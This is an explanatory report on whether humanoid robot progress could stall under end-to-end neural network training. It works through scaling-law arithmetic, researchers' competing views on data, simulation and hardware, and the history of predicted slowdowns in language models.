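# Could AI progress stall at the limits of neural networks and end-to-end training? The test of humanoid robots

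## What end-to-end training is and what a stall would mean

End-to-end training means training one neural network to turn raw sensor input, such as camera images, into the final output, such as motor commands, with no hand-designed stages in between. In robotics it competes with the older modular approach, in which separate programs perceive the scene, plan an action and control the motors. Humanoid robots are a demanding test of end-to-end training. They have two arms and a roughly human upper body, and are meant to work in places built for people.

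Researchers disagree about how far that approach can go. The sufficiency view is that existing methods, with more data, computing and engineering, are enough to build capable humanoid robots. The stall view is that these methods will reach diminishing returns or a hard limit first, and progress will stop unless researchers find new ideas.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The final output might be the speed of each motor in a robot's arm. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is useless.

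Training needs examples with known answers. A training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the known answer. This error is called the loss. The program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes all those small changes. After very many such changes, the outputs come close to the right answers, although nobody has written a rule for producing them. Engineers then test the network on examples they held back from training, because a large network can memorise the ones it has seen.

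### Modular and end-to-end robots

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of Stanford University courses, describes the modular design as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of the scene. Planning software combines these descriptions over time, picks an action and works out a path. Control software drives the motors along the path and corrects deviations. In the book's example of a small drone, the parts run at different rates: the object detector about 30 times a second, the three-dimensional map twice, the path planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times. Engineers can test each part alone, and after a crash they have a fair chance of finding the one at fault. The drawback is that each stage passes on only the information its designers thought to include.

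Speech transcription has already moved to end-to-end training. Engineers used to write separate programs to cut a recording into short segments, detect the basic sounds, assemble sounds into words, and assemble words into sentences. A single network trained to turn raw audio into text did far better, given enough data and computing power. Eric Jang (2021), then a research scientist at Google, asked in his talk *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* whether robotics would go the same way, using the example of spreading jam on toast.

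A programmer would naturally split the job of putting jam on toast into routines: hold the toast still, scoop jam with the knife, drop it on the bread, spread it evenly. Each routine assumes that the one before it worked. But the bread may still be soft because nobody plugged in the toaster. The jar may be nearly empty, or the last slice in the loaf may be lying crust side up. The robot may have damaged itself while scooping, and nothing checks for this before the next routine begins. Every such case needs its own code, and new cases keep coming up. In an end-to-end system, these cases go into the training data instead of into code, and the training process has to find a network that gets jam onto the toast in all of them.

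The example is a good argument against writing everything by hand, but a weaker one for the sufficiency view, because it doesn't show how much data the awkward cases would take, and Jang himself denied believing that machine learning has unlimited capability. The trained network in an end-to-end system is also hard to inspect, so faults in the data tend to go unnoticed. Jang once traced a problem to a recording in which the robot did nothing for five minutes, probably because the operator had forgotten to stop recording.

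In practice the two designs overlap. Many robots that count as end-to-end still have hand-written code at the lowest level, such as a solver that converts a desired hand position into joint angles. Jang warned that if engineers replace that solver some months after recording the data, a network trained on the old recordings no longer works as well. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a robot with one network still has to see, think and act in some form, even where its software has no visible boundary between the three.

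### Demonstrations, trial and error, and pretraining

Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's next action its policy. In an end-to-end robot, the policy is a neural network, and there are two main ways to train it.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. A person usually supplies them, often by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the person's commands. In *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy controls a simulated robot arm. It receives images with depth from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist, along with the arm's joint angles and hand position. It outputs seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for the gripper. In two of the paper's three tasks, a scripted program supplied the demonstrations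 instead of a person. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, points out that with imitation learning, engineers don't have to design a score for the robot's behavior, and the robot does much less risky experimenting. But successful demonstrations rarely contain the situations that the policy's own mistakes create, so a small slip can lead to a situation unlike any in the training examples.

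Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries something and receives a numerical reward for how well it turned out. The training program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Formally, the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) treats as the method's defining feature that nobody has to know the correct movements in advance. However, someone must write a reward that captures the task, and the robot has to survive its failures. Simulation helps with those failures because a simulated fall doesn't damage the robot. Many projects combine the two methods.

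A robot foundation model is a large network that developers first train on data from many tasks, and often many kinds of robot, and then adapt to a particular robot and job. The most prominent type is the vision-language-action model. It starts from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, so it doesn't have to learn everything about objects and language from robot recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, defines these models as systems that take in images and a written or spoken instruction and directly generate control commands. This definition excludes a language model that only picks from a menu of ready-made skills, such as "grasp" or "open drawer", because a separate program then controls the robot's movements.

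### The price of halving failures

Researchers often describe the effect of more data with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing grows. The usual form is a power law. For a robot attempting one task it reads:

failure rate = A × N^(−b)

Here N is the amount of training data, for example the number of demonstrations. A sets the overall level of failure, and the exponent b sets how fast extra data reduces it. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula is a straight line with slope −b, which makes it easy to fit and tempting to extend beyond the data.

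Suppose a robot has N demonstrations and its builders want half as many failures. They need some larger number M for which

A × M^(−b) = ½ × A × N^(−b)

The A cancels, which leaves (M/N)^b = 2, and therefore M = 2^(1/b) × N. Each halving multiplies the data needed by 2^(1/b). With b = 0.5 that factor is 2², or 4, and with b = 0.2 it is 2⁵, or 32. A second halving multiplies the data by the same factor again, which brings the total to 16 times the original data in the first case and 1,024 times in the second. Returns diminish in the sense that each halving requires more additional data than the one before.

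Small differences in b therefore have a large effect on how much data a robot needs. If a robot fails in 10 per cent of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations, reducing that to 1 per cent takes a total of 100,000 demonstrations if b is 0.5, and 100 million if b is 0.2. At a minute each, 100 million demonstrations would take about 190 years of continuous recording. Both values of b are realistic, since Xu and colleagues measured exponents from 0.06 to 0.72 in their simulated tasks.

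The formula also leaves open what N should count. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a policy's performance in new places, with new objects, improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects it had trained on. Extra demonstrations in the same places with the same objects improved performance quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off. A team that collects all its data in one kitchen could therefore mistake a lack of variety in its data for a limit of the method. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that the formula came from language modelling, where it predicts loss on held-out text. For robots, a lower loss is a poor guide to success at the task, so the failure rate has to come from actual attempts.

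### Diminishing returns and ceilings

A pure power law never flattens completely. With enough data the failure rate gets as close to zero as anyone likes. To describe a system that does flatten, researchers add a constant:

failure rate = F + A × N^(−b)

F is a floor under the failure rate, because more data shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect for three invented robots that all start with a 10 per cent failure rate after 1,000 demonstrations.

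| Demonstrations | b = 0.5, no floor | b = 0.2, no floor | b = 0.5, floor of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The robot in the last column can never get its failure rate below 2 per cent, but it fails less often than the slowly improving robot in the middle column until both have trained on about two million demonstrations. Anyone who compared them earlier would choose the robot with less room to improve. Real measurements are also noisier than the figures in the table. If a robot fails in 2.5 per cent of 300 test attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 5 per cent.

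Fitting the standard formula to data does not establish whether error has a floor above zero. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted the formula to artificial error curves whose true floor was exactly zero. Depending on the curve's shape, the fitted floor made up as much as 98 per cent of the remaining error. In the 117 published curves he examined, none of them chosen with humanoids in mind, the typical fitted floor made up 96 per cent, a figure that a curve with no floor can also produce. A reported ceiling may therefore be only slow progress measured over a narrow range.

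A genuine ceiling is a level of performance that more data and computing cannot pass while the rest of the system stays the same. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes the simplest case, in which a network has too few parameters for its data. The loss stops falling however much data engineers add, but a bigger network lowers it again. In robots, the limit may come from a missing sensor. Xu and colleagues estimated a limit on the precision of their simulated arm and found that it changed when they added a wrist camera or used better demonstrations. A ceiling supports the stall view only if raising it takes a scientific discovery, rather than something like a forty-dollar camera.

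### What would count as a stall

For humanoid robots, a stall would mean that their abilities stop improving in any way that matters before they can do the job. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for AI in general, illustrates "Progress Stalls" with passenger aircraft and "Progress Slows" with antibiotics. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made higher speeds impractical for carrying passengers. Antibiotic discovery had its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, then continued at a slower rate as the easy finds ran out.

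AI progress could stall for three reasons, and people who predict a stall do not always say which they mean. Research may produce no new ideas. Scaling may stop working, so that more data and larger networks bring little or no improvement. Or money and data may run out while scaling still works. The OECD scenario combines the first two, because existing methods reach their limits and no major innovation arrives to replace them.

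These matter very unequally to the dispute over humanoids. The sufficiency view accepts the first, a drought of ideas, because it holds that no other important idea is needed. Such a drought would stall progress only if existing methods also fell short. The disagreement is over scaling and its cost, which are hard to separate under a power law, because improvement never quite ends and further progress depends on whether someone will pay for the next halving of the error.

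As a rough guide, halving the failure rate takes 1/b doublings of the data, which is two doublings if b is 0.5 and five if b is 0.2. If the supply of useful data doubles every year, failures therefore halve every two years or every five. Progress looks steady only while the supply keeps growing, because each halving takes far more data than the last. The data used to train leading AI models grew about 2.6-fold a year from 2010, according to the OECD report, which also cautions that scaling laws are trends in past data and are not guaranteed to continue. It is unclear whether robot data can grow nearly that fast, because most of it has to come from machines and people doing things in real time.

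### What a capable humanoid robot would have to do

*Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), which grades humanoid robots for the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, found that the term "humanoid robot" has no accepted definition. Its own definition requires a torso, two arms, sensors and some means of moving about, which can be legs, wheels or tracks. A head is optional.

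In this report, a capable humanoid robot is one that does varied manual work in unfamiliar places, reliably and without a human operator. This excludes robots that have mastered only one station on a production line, robots that work only in rooms from their training data, and teleoperated robots, whose skill comes from the person controlling them.

The reliability condition connects this definition to the power law. A chore such as clearing a kitchen might take a hundred separate actions. If each action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it finishes the chore in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per action, it finishes in about 90 per cent. Cutting failures per action tenfold takes 100 times as much data if b is 0.5, and 100,000 times as much if b is 0.2. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again needs far less data.

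The definition used here is at about level 4 for manipulation on the five-level scales of the OECD's 2025 AI Capability Indicators. A robot at that level can unload a dishwasher or assemble objects amid clutter. The OECD allows that it may need a person to confirm what it does, but the definition here does not. Level 5 matches a skilled human, and the OECD's experts put the best systems of late 2024 at level 2. Jordan and colleagues reserve the top of their scale for robots that work reliably in unknown and changing conditions, and call that level visionary. They also note that many profitable jobs in factories and warehouses need much less, so humanoids could sell well even if progress stalled short of the definition.

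## The argument that existing methods are enough, and the reply that returns run out

The argument for the sufficiency view has four premises:

1. End-to-end learning has already beaten hand-designed stages in speech, vision and language.
2. Robots have had little training data so far, so their present clumsiness is weak evidence against the method.
3. Robot bodies are already good enough.
4. The remaining work is engineering, such as collecting data, training larger networks and finding faults.

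### Jang's case for end-to-end robots

In his 2021 talk, *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots*, Eric Jang gave three reasons for end-to-end learning, one of which was its record in other fields. He asked what, if anything, makes robotics different, and pointed to a Google system called QT-Opt that could already pick up objects it had never seen, using a single colour camera and the position of its arm.

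Another argument was that animals often get by without the full picture of the world that a modular robot builds. A honeybee coming in to land keeps the image of its target growing at a constant rate, which slows the bee down as it gets closer. Researchers in Mandyam Srinivasan's laboratory tested this by spinning a painted spiral, which made the image seem to grow faster or slower. The bees changed speed as predicted. A bee that flies this way doesn't have to work out where the target is or plan a path to it. Training on raw images can find shortcuts like this that a programmer might never think of.

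Jang's remaining reason was that people can't fully describe how they see or handle things. Someone who recognises a cow may mention its nose, its ears and its black-and-white patches, but they make up this justification afterwards, and it leaves out most of what a program would need. A program therefore has to learn such skills from data.

The examples of the bee and the cow are reasons to expect learned robots to beat programmed ones, but they don't show that learning will produce a capable humanoid. Jang didn't claim that learning had unlimited capability, and acknowledged that classical control still did better on some tasks.

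He also raised problems that he did not know how to solve, including memory. Many of his lab's policies chose each action using information from a single instant, so a robot that put a dish in the oven could not remember doing so. Training on N recordings of T steps each takes computation proportional to between N × T and N × T², depending on the type of network, so recordings ten times as long require 10 to 100 times as much computation.

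Three years later, in March 2024, Jang was more confident. By then he was in charge of AI at the humanoid company 1X, which was betting that existing methods were enough. He wrote that the hardware was ready and that "all of the pieces are already there" in research papers from the previous ten years. The same essay lists open problems that he called tough but solvable: how a robot can tell whether it will manage a task, how it can foresee that an action is dangerous, and how it can improve from its own experience. Some of these look like engineering, but he also wrote that simulations model many real phenomena too crudely, and fixing that might take an idea that nobody has published.

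Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, now expects robots to learn most of what they need from other sources, such as video from cameras that people wear while doing chores, with only a small amount of data from the robot itself. He counts this discovery among the most profound breakthroughs in robot learning of the last few years, and his examples of it date from 2023 to 2026. This fits poorly with his 2024 claim that all the pieces were there. The networks already existed, but some of the knowledge of what to train them on came later.

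He predicts that the first two or three general-purpose home robots will go on sale in October 2027. They would tidy up and fold laundry for a few thousand enthusiasts, but he says they would not be useful enough to replace a person. Even if he is right about the date, those robots would not meet this report's definition of a capable humanoid.

### Vedder's one remaining research task

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate text from the internet, then added carefully chosen examples, and from 2024 used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. He says robots are still in the imitation stages and have far less data to imitate. He doesn't expect imitation alone to make them reliable, because people can't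 go on correcting a robot by hand for every new task. In his view, the last job for researchers is to get reinforcement learning to work for robots.

He is highly confident that engineers will do it by building a simulation from a real place and task, training the policy there by trial and error, and then moving it to the physical robot.

It is unclear whether this concedes that an important idea is missing, but the ingredients are old. *Reticulating Splines*, on the blog argmin, traces training in simulation back to optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions that minimise a cost. In 1962 Arthur Bryson published a method that simulates a system, calculates how much each control decision affected the cost, and adjusts the decisions accordingly. Companies are also building what Vedder describes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announced that the company had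 taken over SceniX, a firm whose software turns one physical task into many simulated variations.

According to the argmin post, nobody knows how accurate a simulation has to be. More detail does not always help, and in one driving study a crude model of a car worked as well as a more realistic one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robot maker Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and ran it unchanged on a real robot, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

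Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a reason why some tasks are hard to teach with reinforcement learning. A computer has to be able to check the result, and the AI also has to be able to attempt the task a thousand times in parallel, in identical copies. Programmers can copy a software project in seconds, while imitations of ordinary websites take a lot of labour to build. Patel was writing about AI that operates computers, but a kitchen full of food and wet dishes is surely harder to copy than a website.

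So Vedder does concede something, because good enough simulations may depend on a way of simulating soft or slippery objects that nobody has found yet. In that case, an important idea is missing, and Vedder is forecasting that researchers will find it. Existing methods may still suffice if hiring more people to build the simulations would make them good enough.

### Why returns might run out

People who expect a stall argue that each gain requires more resources than the last, that robots will always encounter new rare situations, and that robot data has to be made because there is no large stock of it to collect.

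The first claim follows from the power law, and optimists can accept it. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) notes that researchers have found power laws in language modelling, vision and reinforcement learning. The two sides dispute how steep the curve is for robots and how far along it robots must get to be useful.

Rare situations could make the curve very shallow. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, accept that scaling helps self-driving cars but consider it too slow when the aim is an extremely low error rate in rare, dangerous situations. Their company's companion article, Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, gives a mathematical version for a simple network with one hidden layer. A number β describes how heavy the tail of rare cases is, with values closer to 1 meaning a heavier tail. The amount of training T needed to reach a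 given error grows as

T ∝ (1/error)^(2β/(β − 1))

With β = 1.25 the exponent is 10, so halving the error takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as much training. As β approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. Mobileye conjectures, but has not proved, that deeper networks would do even worse.

Mobileye, which sells driving technology, proposes using its own tool to search for failures so that engineers can deal with them separately. This weakens the case for a stall, because engineers who can search for rare cases don't have to wait for them to occur naturally, and the search is itself a kind of engineering. But it works only for failures that a person or program can find before they do harm.

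The claim about data is that robots have nothing like the stock of text available to language models. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) points out that GPT-3, a language model, learned from about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from the internet, and that the stock of good text is roughly a thousand times larger. In September 2026 the largest open dataset of robots at work held 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Working robots could record more, but Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which robots need data before they can do useful work but must be doing useful work to produce much data. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, has put the shortage of data at 100,000 years.

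If Jang is right about transfer, recordings of people can replace most recordings of robots, so that shortage matters less. People still have to make the recordings, but recording a person with a head-mounted camera costs less than recording a robot with an operator.

### What roboticists say when they argue about it

The question dominated the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. Nishanth Kumar, a PhD student at MIT, collected the arguments he heard there in IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024). The most common argument in favour was Jang's first one. Large networks trained on huge datasets had just solved problems in vision and language that had looked intractable three or four years earlier, so the argument went that the same approach might work in robotics.

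The obvious objection was the lack of data. Kumar's example of a company with the right kind of data was Tesla, which had more than 100,000 cars on the road recording how people drive. No humanoid maker has a comparable working fleet. Some researchers he heard wanted to build on existing images, text and video and then "sprinkle in" robot data, according to a passage quoted in nnnnico's 2025 discussion thread about the article. Jang now holds a similar view.

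In May 2025 six roboticists debated the same question in Atlanta, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the exchange in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. The organisers had assigned the speakers their sides, and Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, notes that the speakers moved towards their own, more moderate opinions as the event went on.

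Daniela Rus of MIT, arguing for data-driven methods, said that equations describe controlled settings well but break down in messy ones. Her group records volunteers as they cook, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press. Her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake showed a two-armed robot coring and slicing apples of different sizes and firmness. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. If that result holds up, it is important because recovery keeps small errors from ruining a long chore. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued that experiments should come before theory, since roboticists who wait for a full theory of a complex task may never start.

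On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that robots learn little from more examples of the same kind, and that only data containing something new is worth having. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the energy and tedious human labour that large models require. He added that a system can handle more than 99 per cent of cases and still fail catastrophically in the rest. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, warned that without models of how the world works, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't."

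Tedrake admitted that watching successful demonstrations day after day had helped convince him. That may be reasonable for someone who also sees the failures, but outsiders mostly see videos. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video can show the one success in a hundred attempts.

The speakers who argued for data also didn't defend Jang's 2024 claim that existing methods are enough. Rus argued that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't suit robots, and that robots need newer designs that learn from less data. Tedrake wanted sensors for force and touch, and thought that solving robotics might take decades. So someone can believe that data will solve robotics and still expect several new ideas along the way. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* takes a similar position. It predicts that data will solve robotics eventually,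 but that teleoperated demonstrations will run out and robots will have to collect data for themselves.

Kumar's later research also complicates the premise that end-to-end learning beats hand-designed stages. He and his colleagues built TiPToP, a modular planner that needs no training on the robot it controls. Woods, in *Radically Accessible Robotics with MIT CSAIL PhD Student Nishanth Kumar* (2026), describes a test in which an outside group at the University of Pennsylvania compared TiPToP with a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. That model had been trained for the purpose on 350 hours of demonstrations. It did better on tasks that called for quick reactions, while TiPToP did better on tasks such as packing a box, where an early choice limits later ones. This evidence suggests that existing methods might be enough for humanoids only if end-to-end learning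 is combined with some hand-designed planning. Kumar thinks the robot equivalent of ChatGPT could arrive within 18 months.

### Bodies or brains

The best test of the premise that robot bodies are good enough is *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in which Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, disagree about it. They were discussing a much more distant goal, AI that could keep itself going if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty. Much of the gap comes from their views on robots.

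Cotra observed that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots are not very useful. She suspects that their control software limits them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars.

Lee disagreed, starting with the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot compared with picking something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots lack even the sensors to record what human touch involves.

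Lee also worried that parts would wear out. If an elbow motor grinds down after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it, however good its software is. He gave the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years earlier, they had worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough.

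Starship is a good argument for long delays, but it doesn't show that returns from existing methods run out, because cheaper repairs and longer-lasting motors are the kind of improvements engineering tends to deliver. Lee did suggest that matching a human body, which heals its own cuts, might need a different kind of technology, and that would count against the view that existing methods are enough. Similarly, aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

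Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which production might bring down. If nobody could do it at any price, something besides money is missing. Dexterous hands are already on sale, and the best from one leading maker cost $50,000 each in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, though the price doesn't show how well they work. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted bigger knobs to their machines.

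Teleoperation is a rough test of whether a robot is limited by its body or its control policy. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, the robot's body can do that job, but its policy isn't good enough. The hardware premise is therefore easier to defend for a particular job than for the varied work in the definition. Teleoperation doesn't show how long the body will last, so durability needs separate evidence.

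### Diminishing returns can still be enough

The two views are not exact opposites, because a robot can show diminishing returns at every step and still become useful. From the power law, the extra data needed to get from the present failure rate to an acceptable one is

data multiple = (present failure rate ÷ acceptable failure rate)^(1/b)

Suppose a robot fails in 10 per cent of attempts, and the supply of useful data doubles every year. The table shows how much data the robot needs for an easy job and for a strict one, and how long it takes to get that data.

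| Acceptable failure rate | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 times the data, about 5 years | 3,125 times, about 12 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 times, about 13 years | 10 billion times, about 33 years |

Returns diminish in every cell, but at the steeper exponent the robot is ready for the easy job in about five years, while at the shallower one the strict job is practically out of reach. The standards differ because people might put up with a robot that drops one sock in fifty, but nobody would let one that drops one glass in fifty clear their table. Proving that returns diminish is therefore not enough to show that progress will stall. That also depends on the job and how much data the robot's builders can afford.

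Reaching the easy job might also help with the next step, since working robots earn money and record data. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* gives reasons to doubt that this will help much. Most robots at work today depend on large, specialised support teams, and the data the robots collect is probably worth less than their makers think.

### Four combinations

Whether existing methods suffice is a separate question from whether researchers will keep having new ideas. Together the two questions give four possible futures.

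| | New ideas keep coming | New ideas stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing methods suffice** | Capable humanoids arrive, probably sooner than data and spending alone would suggest | Capable humanoids arrive at a pace set by data, money and engineering |
| **Existing methods fall short** | Capable humanoids arrive after one or more discoveries, at a date that is hard to predict | Progress stalls |

Only one of the four outcomes is a stall. To predict it, someone who thinks existing methods will fall short has to argue separately that the missing ideas won't come, or won't come before investors give up. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that existing methods fall short and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that new ideas fail to arrive in time. The chance of a stall is then only 10 per cent, even though the forecaster thinks the sufficiency view is as likely to be wrong as right.

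Jang's latest argument is mostly about the supply of ideas. He compares robotics to a gas, where no single particle affects the behaviour of the whole. Individual projects get stuck, but so many university labs and companies are now trying different bodies, networks and kinds of data that he expects their combined progress to be smooth. The comparison depends on the labs failing independently. If most of them rely on imitation learning and buy similar data, one obstacle could hold them all up.

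How to forecast progress in robotics depends on whether existing methods are enough. If they are, a forecaster can measure how failures fall with more data, estimate how fast the data will grow, and work out a date. New ideas would only bring that date forward. If existing methods fall short, the date depends on discoveries, so the forecast has to cover a wide range of years. Past progress doesn't reliably show which situation robotics is in, because a series of new ideas can produce as smooth a curve as feeding more data to an old method.

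## Language models: the slowdown predicted from 2021 and what followed

Researchers have been forecasting a slowdown in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for long enough that their forecasts can now be checked. Language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text, are the obvious place to check them because companies have spent heavily on making these models larger.

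### The 2021 forecast

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) warned in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that each gain in accuracy required so much more computing than the last that progress would soon become unaffordable.

Their argument began with theory. A statistical error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. Modern networks also have more parameters than training examples, which means that the network has to grow with the data, by another factor of k². Training cost is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples:

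computing needed ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

A tenfold improvement therefore takes at least 10,000 times as much computing.

Real systems did worse, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the technical paper behind the article. It drew on 1,058 research papers on image recognition, translation and three other tasks, and had the most data on ImageNet, a test in which systems label photographs. On logarithmic scales, the ImageNet error rate fell along a line of slope −0.11 as computing increased. This is a power law with b at about 0.11 and computing in place of data. The computing needed therefore grows with about the ninth power of the improvement, and halving the error takes about 500 times as much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that power ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much computing.

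The best system of the time mislabelled 11.5 per cent of the photographs. By extending the line, the team projected that cutting this to 5 per cent would take 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. That is 100,000 times the computing the best system used. An exponent of 9 gives only about 1,800 times. The larger figure matches an exponent of about 14, which the team got when they estimated computing from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. Another curve fitted the past about as well but implied a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output.

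Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They thought researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on these problems, so they predicted much slower progress only if the field failed to adapt. They also saw some hope in the gap between the fourth power in theory and the ninth in practice, because it might mean that better algorithms remained to be found.

A small simulation in the 2020 paper bears on the choice between modular and end-to-end robots. It used an invented problem with 1,000 possible causes, only ten of which mattered. A model restricted to those ten reached a certain accuracy after 15 observations. A model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to reach the same accuracy, or 175 with a technique that favours simple explanations. A model built on nine right causes and one wrong one learned quickly at first but then stopped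 improving. Hand design therefore greatly reduces the data needed, as long as the designers include everything that matters.

### Marcus's wall and Sutskever's single internet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more sceptical. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he pointed out that scaling laws are only observed trends and may not last, and that they measure how well a network predicts words, which is different from understanding them. DeepMind and others had found that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one test by Marcus and Ernie Davis, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

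Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit codes that a program manipulates by rules, as in algebra. His best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for each game. A program built purely on symbols beat the best neural network by a score of 3 to 1.

The slowdown seemed to arrive in late 2024, when the press declared scaling dead. AI companies were reportedly getting weaker gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In the power law, this means N has a maximum, so error stops falling once a model has learned from all the useful text, even if the method is sound. Sutskever did not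 predict a general stall, and he suggested that AI-generated data, or more computing when a model answers, might bring further progress.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, underwhelmed many people, and that GPT-5 then used less computing for pretraining than GPT-4.5. But the article gives reasons to think the reduction was partly a choice. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that another full step up in size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance.

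OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* has since shown how flat this period was. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case mostly the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5.

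Some of the flatness may only reflect a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so a better model can end up with the same score. If the figures are right, however, a forecast of a stall in pretraining alone would have looked correct for nearly three years.

### Rewarding correct answers

Language models kept improving during those years because companies added another kind of training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that roboticists also use, on problems whose answers a computer can check.

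The model gets a problem, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program to write that has to pass certain tests. It writes out its working, often at great length, and then an answer. A checking program marks the answer right or wrong. Over a very large number of attempts, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write example solutions. The network learns methods that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. A model trained like this also tends to do better when it has more time to work before answering, which gives its developers another way to use computing power to improve results.

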